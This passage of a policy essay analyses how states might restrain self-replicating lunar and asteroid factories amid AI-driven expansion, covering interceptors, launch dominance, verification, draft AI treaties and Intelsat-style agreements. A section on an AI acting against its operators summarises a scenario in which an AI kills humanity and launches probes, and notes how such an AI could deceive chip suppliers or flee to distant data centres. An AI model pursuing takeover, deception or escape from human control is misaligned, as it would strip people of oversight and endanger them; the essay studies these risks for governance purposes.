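A missile or spacecraft that can stop a seed can also destroy a satellite, and rivals would have to plan for both uses. McNamara told reporters that "action leads to reaction" and described the orbital bomb as part of such a cycle. The United States kept a large bomber force, the Soviet Union designed a weapon to catch the bombers on the ground, and the United States built new radars to restore the bombers' warning. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already told the Senate that the country had to be able to deal with orbiting weapons "with or without a treaty", according to *The Orbital Bombing System*, a press clipping from 1967.

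The cycle would be easier to start now. China, Russia and the United States have shown that they can hit satellites from the ground, and they probably all have spacecraft that can approach and interfere with other satellites. The United States is also developing interceptors to be based in orbit as part of its Golden Dome missile defence. If it said some of these interceptors were for stopping replicators, China would have no good way to check the claim.

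Fear of interception could also make replicators more dangerous. A state that expected an attack on its lunar factory might send several seeds instead of one, scatter them, or design them to multiply faster so that some would survive. It might also hurry to launch before the interceptors were ready.

Governments could reduce these risks by keeping the interceptors few and on the ground. A dozen could not destroy the thousands of satellites in a network such as Starlink, but they could still threaten the small number of missile-warning satellites in high orbits, which would especially alarm nuclear-armed states. Joint control would be more reassuring, but the partners would have to agree before anyone could fire, and the seed's owner might be one of them. If the factory still needs chips from Earth, a supplier can refuse to send the next shipment on the first day of suspicion, without threatening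 anyone's satellites.

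## Whether restraint could hold against AI-driven expansion

Refusing to send parts works only while a factory needs them, and governments have months to argue only if the machines multiply slowly. Advanced AI could make factories less dependent on those parts and help the machines multiply faster. It could also make governments less willing to hold back, because whoever expanded first might gain a permanent lead.

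### What AI changes

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI systems can do researchers' work, a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. At ten times the usual pace, a problem that would have taken engineers 30 years, such as making chips from lunar soil, would take three. Physical tests would speed up less, because a furnace takes just as long to heat when AI runs it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations and better-designed experiments to make up much of the difference. That is more convincing for chip design than for smelting in low gravity, where engineers have hardly any data for simulations.

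AI could also shorten doubling times. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a humanoid robot costs $100,000, does work worth $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself in a little over five months, so an owner who reinvested all the earnings could double the number of robots in about that time. The example assumes that factories on Earth already exist to build the robots, whereas a lunar plant would have to dig and smelt its own materials and cast every part. Robots would also earn less as they became more common. Still, the one-year replication time that NASA's team assumed in 1980 no longer looks especially fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their mass in under a week, though they do not predict that industry will grow that fast.

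AI would also make human crews less important. Metzger's lunar plan relied at first on operators on Earth, who can cope with a round-trip radio delay of about 2.6 seconds to the Moon. The round-trip delay to an asteroid two astronomical units away is over half an hour, so machines there would have to run themselves. AI would therefore help most in the asteroid belt, where other governments would also find it hardest to see what was happening. Fewer people would know about a secret programme. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, but a largely automated programme might employ a few dozen.

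### The advantage of moving first

Countries have often turned a temporary lead in technology into lasting territorial gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia, whose territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia still benefits from that land. Far more is available in space, since the Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. Whoever captured most of that output could outgrow everyone else without fighting or even making anyone poorer, so rivals would have no invasion to respond to.

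Latecomers would also be at a disadvantage because they would have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity, while a factory on the Moon could launch machinery out of the Moon's gravity with about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram.

The usual reply is that rivals with the same technology would start almost together, because none of them would let another grow unopposed for a year. Whether a small gap matters depends on the doubling time. If both sides start with equal seeds and grow at the same rate,

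leader's mass ÷ follower's mass = 2^(head start / doubling time)

| Head start | Doubling every year | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.12 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times | 4,096 times |

With yearly doubling, a month's head start would put the leader only 6 per cent ahead, too little to dominate. A follower with a better design could also overcome a late start. If it doubled every ten months, it would take five years to match a leader that had started a year earlier and doubled every twelve. New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023), a summary of a study for American military planners, likewise notes that the advantage of innovating first can fade as adversaries adapt.

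The reply is weaker if growth speeds up as industry expands. In a toy model by MacAskill and Moorhouse, the leader's economy goes from 20 times the size of the follower's at one point to about 150 times at the next, although both follow the same growth path. The reply also depends on rivals being able to reach space equally easily and noticing that the race has begun. Even if the reply is right, it gives little reason to expect restraint, because the rivals start together only if all of them are racing.

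### Rival states with obedient AI

Suppose that the United States and China both have AI that does what they tell it to, and that either could send a seed. They have agreed not to, and each watches the other. In most repeated dealings, a state that cheats gains once and then loses the other's cooperation for years, so a patient government keeps its word. Replicators weaken this reasoning, because a cheat that got far enough ahead would never need the other's cooperation again. The pact would then depend on catching the cheat in time. Cheating does not pay if

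chance of being caught in time ≥ (W − P) / (W − C)

Here W is what the government would gain by winning outright, P is what it gets from keeping the pact, and C is what it would have left after being caught and punished. If a government values resources in proportion to its share, winning might be worth 100, an equal split 50 and being caught 30. The chance of being caught then has to be at least 50/70, or 71 per cent, to deter it. If half the solar system is worth almost as much to it as the whole, the values might be 100, 90 and 60, and a 25 per cent chance is enough.

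MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments should reason more as in the second case, because advanced AI could create so much wealth that a guaranteed 20 per cent of it would be better than a 20 per cent chance of having it all. This argument is persuasive about wealth but less so about security, since a government that fears domination cares about having less than its rival, however rich both become. Its values may therefore be closer to those in the first case.

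A pact could probably pass even the stricter test on the Moon. A camera and an infrared sensor in lunar orbit should reveal a factory by the time it has made its first or second copy, which leaves some time to respond if the number of factories doubles yearly. In the asteroid belt, a system could grow unseen for ten years, so the chance of detecting it in time would be low unless somebody had inspected the cargo or tracked the probe as it left. Shorter doubling times would make the test harder to pass in both places.

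The punishment must also be one the other state would carry out. Launching its own replicators would be the obvious retaliation, but that would end the restraint the pact was meant to protect. Withholding chips or launches would do less damage and would be easier to reverse if the accusation proved false. If a mistaken accusation had a 2 per cent chance of destroying the pact each year, the pact would have only a two-in-three chance of lasting 20 years. The two governments would therefore need a quick way to check each other's explanations before retaliating.

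### One country with nearly all the launches

Rivals might have equally good AI but very unequal access to space. SpaceX made 170 orbital launch attempts in 2025, about 52 per cent of the world's orbital launches, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). In a November 2026 podcast from *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, which researches rapid AI progress, Tom Davidson interviews the physicist Avi Parrack about how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch *capacity* once Starship is flying.

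The table gives a rough estimate of what 99 per cent would require. It assumes that the rest of the world makes 150 launches a year carrying ten tonnes each, or 1,500 tonnes in total, and that each Starship carries 100 tonnes. It ignores other American rockets. The last column assumes that rivals increase their capacity tenfold.

| Starship flights | Tonnes a year | American share now | Share if rivals grow tenfold |
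|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 5,200 | 78% | 26% |
| One a day | 36,500 | 96% | 71% |
| Four a day | 146,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 27 a day, Musk's goal | About 1 million | Over 99% | 98% |

The projection therefore needs about four Starship flights a day, with no growth in launches by anyone else. A reader commenting on an earlier Forethought podcast about orbital data centres put the chance of even daily flights by 2032 below 5 per cent. American launch sites and regulators are already under strain, according to an industry study described in Ex Terra's *U.S. Launch Capacity Could Fall Short as Satellite Demand Surges*. China is also catching up. CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* mentions Chinese milestones in recovering rocket boosters, which must be recovered before they can be reused. An American share above 90 per cent is plausible for some years, but it would be unwise to base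 a lasting rule on it.

Even a 99 per cent share of launch would not let the United States keep others out. If landing one tonne on the Moon takes about five tonnes in low orbit, the rest of the world could still use its 1,500 tonnes a year to land 300. That is enough for three seeds of the size NASA's team proposed, or 25 of Metzger's. Launch dominance would help the United States win a race, but the country could prevent one only by force.

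Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States might use interceptors in orbit to lock rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. According to Forethought's summary, Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. Using it would contradict the freedom of access in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, and would probably start the conflict that a rule on replicators should help avoid.

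The United States could take a milder approach and restrict only what its own rockets carry. It could do this through launch licences within months, and no rival could veto it. Supervision would be fairly simple because SpaceX made more than 95 per cent of American launches in 2024, according to Guenther (2025), who warned of monopoly in a piece for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. But SpaceX's dominance would also give it great influence over the officials supervising it. Other countries would know that the United States could exempt its own projects or drop the rule at any time, so they would have good reason to build their own rockets.

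A treaty would take longer than a rule imposed by the United States, but it would bind the United States too, which would give China a reason to stay in the treaty and help with tracking. It could also outlast the American lead. An imposed rule makes sense as a stopgap while governments negotiate, especially if the United States publishes the terms and applies them to its own missions.

The United States would have reasons to bargain despite its lead in launches. The most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, whose factories use Dutch machines. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes both suppliers as currently irreplaceable. If lunar factories still needed imported chips, controlling 99 per cent of launches would give a country much less than full control of lunar industry. China might also pull ahead in industry on Earth. Parrack and Davidson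 consider a "grand bargain" in which the two countries' different strengths would matter even without a space race.

### An AI that acts against its operators

A treaty can bind states, but an AI system that disobeyed its operators would not treat it as binding. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story with two endings. In the one where countries keep racing, an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Once it has enough robots, it kills all humans with a bioweapon and sends von Neumann probes into space, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025). The story is not evidence that this would happen, but it shows that a launch treaty would fail if nobody were alive to enforce it when the probes left.

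The treaty could help only before an AI took over, by limiting the hardware it could use. If an AI took over a lunar factory that needed chips from Earth, it could build only as many copies as the factory's stock of chips allowed, whatever its goals were. Unlike a software lock, which the AI might be able to change, this limit works equally well against a disobedient AI and a dishonest owner.

The AI could still get around a limit on imports by deceiving or bribing the people who ship the chips. Suppliers would need to check each order with people who had counted the machines on site, instead of relying on the factory's own reports. If the AI already controlled chip plants and rocket factories on Earth, restrictions on the Moon would hardly matter. Most of the protection against a disobedient AI therefore has to come from controlling AI on Earth.

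Rules for space can still deny a refuge to an AI that escapes human control. People can cut the power to a data centre on Earth if they act in time, but they could not easily reach one on an asteroid. Orbit is less of a refuge. In an earlier conversation for Forethought, Parrack and Davidson discuss whether data centres there might be safer from theft but more exposed to attack. That exposure would be a drawback for the owners, but useful if they lost control of the AI.

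### When the Moon can launch for itself

All these arrangements rely heavily on launches from Earth, which need large rockets and sites that are easy to spot. A lunar factory could eventually build its own launcher, such as the electromagnetic accelerator SpaceX plans. American licensing would not automatically cover launches from the Moon, because the law that gives the Federal Aviation Administration its authority defines a launch as one from Earth.

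How long control lasts depends on how much machinery the site needs before it can launch anything. A 1,000-tonne industrial base might be able to build a small rocket for a probe like Borgue and Hein's, while an accelerator that could send out heavy equipment might need a base of 10,000 tonnes. Both figures are guesses. A 100-tonne seed would reach 1,000 tonnes after 3.3 doublings and 10,000 tonnes after 6.6.

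| Doubling time | Years to 1,000 tonnes | Years to 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 13 |
| 5 years | 17 | 33 |

NASA hopes to have a permanent base by 2032. If a seed landed that year and doubled every one to two years, control of launches from Earth would start to weaken between about 2035 and 2045. Early machines will probably grow more slowly than that. AI could make them grow faster, but even if they doubled every six months, governments would have more than a year after the landing before that control started to weaken.

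Governments would lose control over launches gradually. A site that could launch probes but not make chips would still depend on shipments from Earth, and so would the probes' descendants. Once the site no longer needed those shipments, governments could influence it only by going through its owner, visiting it or attacking it. A treaty would therefore have to set the conditions for chip-making on the Moon before anyone built a plant there.

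### Draft AI treaties

Some proposals would limit the AI instead of the factory. The most detailed is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. The draft aims to prevent anyone from building *superintelligence*, which it defines as AI capable of destroying humanity. States would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. They would also put every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspection. A council of 15 states could order a surprise inspection by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on it but could not veto inspections.

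The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every such facility from an international airport within 12 hours. No facility on the Moon could meet that condition. If states adopted the rule, lunar factories could use only small computers, which would restrict automation there even though the rule does not mention replicators.

The best argument for this approach is that inspectors can count chips, much as they count spores, without judging what an AI might do. The limits on training are less useful against replicators, because running or copying an existing AI takes no further training. As software improves, 16 chips may also be enough to run a factory. Restraint would be far harder politically than in 1967, because AI companies passed the training limit years ago and states would have to give up something their economies already use.

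The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, recommends a less drastic agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a verified deal that would keep the process reversible while the economy still doubled roughly every year. Pausing only superintelligence would therefore leave plenty of time for a scramble on the Moon.

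The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", which would leave each side's computers vulnerable to attack by the other. A state that moved its chips to the far side of the Moon might escape that threat, so the agreement would need to cover space as well.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that "common danger does not resolve disagreements over relative power". The two countries would still have to settle who kept the lead, who inspected military sites and how to divide the gains. The history of space treaties largely supports him, since the superpowers agreed most easily when neither gave up much. They traded concessions in 1966, but over tracking stations and visits to lunar bases, which mattered far less than leadership in AI.

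### Limits on AI copying itself

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and called for several "red lines" in AI development. One was that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule has to allow approved copying, because companies routinely run thousands of copies of the same AI to serve their customers.

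The idea fits replicators well. Von Neumann's machine finishes reproducing when it copies its tape onto the new machine's blank one, and a robot factory would likewise have to load software into each new robot. If loading the software required a code from people on Earth, the factory could build robots but could not make them work without the code. The rule would place very little burden on an honest operator, and any attempt to copy without a code would be a clear warning.

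The main weakness of requiring approval for each copy is that it does not restrain an owner who wants to expand. A government racing its rivals would approve every copy, and a company approving thousands of robots a day would soon automate the decision. An AI capable of running the factory might also find a way around the lock. The rule is therefore most useful against accidents and the early stages of disobedience, and would need to be paired with a separate limit on how many copies anyone may approve.

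Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a monitor for places too distant for human approval. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI with enough power to overrule everyone else in the new settlement. It would let settlers govern themselves, except that it would stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself. Because it would already be there, it could stop a breach that Earth would not hear about for years.

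The same power is the strongest reason to reject the proposal. Identical monitors could all share one fault, while using varied designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. A bad set of rules could also become permanent. Forethought acknowledges these drawbacks and says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the monitor would enforce only a narrow code. Nobody can give such guarantees today, which is a good reason to delay departures, as the proposal also suggests.

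### AI-assisted verification

AI might ease a problem that Coe and Vaynman identified, which is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal enough to help an attacker. Two rival governments could build an inspecting AI together and check its code. It would run on a sealed computer inside the factory, examine every design and process, and report only whether the plant could make its own chips. The host government would then erase the AI's memory so that its rival learned nothing else about the factory.

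MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "treaty bots" that would enforce an agreement as well as check it. Two countries might, for example, build automated forces that verifiably obey the treaty, which could make promises credible between governments that do not trust each other. AI could do more ordinary work sooner, such as comparing photographs of a lunar site with the record of what has landed there.

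Governments that relied on AI to enforce an agreement would have to trust it, and each would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in its code or chips. The owner of a self-replicating factory could also use equally capable AI to forge the evidence. Distant asteroids are faint, so detecting a breach there would still require better telescopes. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that an AI-enforced agreement could bind both sides indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. It would be safer to let AI report breaches and leave the response to people.

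### Interim agreements on the Intelsat model

MacAskill treats the temporary start of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, as a precedent for laws that expire. Intelsat also shows how a dominant country can share control. Under the 1964 agreements, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least one European member. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. In 1973 the permanent agreements capped the American share at 40 per cent, and an American company began to hand over management of the system.

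An interim agreement on replicators could use similar voting to decide who may send a seed and how many parts it may import. Forethought points out that Intelsat's founders reached agreement within two years of the American law that began the process, partly because they were few and could leave disputes for later. The United States accepted limits that no other country could have forced on it, and it later gave up its majority as promised. In a separate note on AGI (AI as capable as people at almost all mental work), Forethought recommends that the countries in a joint AGI project give outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. In a replicator agreement, those assurances would matter most to China if it stayed out.

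The comparison with Intelsat is weaker on motive. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Washington gave up later influence in return for early control. Forethought concedes that a country expecting its lead to grow would be less willing to make that trade, and the owner of the first replicators might expect that. Intelsat also left out the Soviet Union, which set up a small rival system in 1971. An outsider with one working seed would be a much bigger problem than a rival satellite system. Forethought leaves open whether members could enforce anything against a partner that had gained a decisive advantage.

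Timing would be the hardest part of Intelsat's example to copy. Nine years passed between its interim and permanent agreements, long enough for a 100-tonne seed that doubled every year to grow to 51,200 tonnes. Setting a fixed date for the next negotiation would therefore be unsafe, but the members of a replicator agreement could cap the machinery on each site at, say, four times the landed mass, and forbid further copying until they had agreed on new terms. The owner would reach that cap in two years and would then have a strong reason to negotiate.
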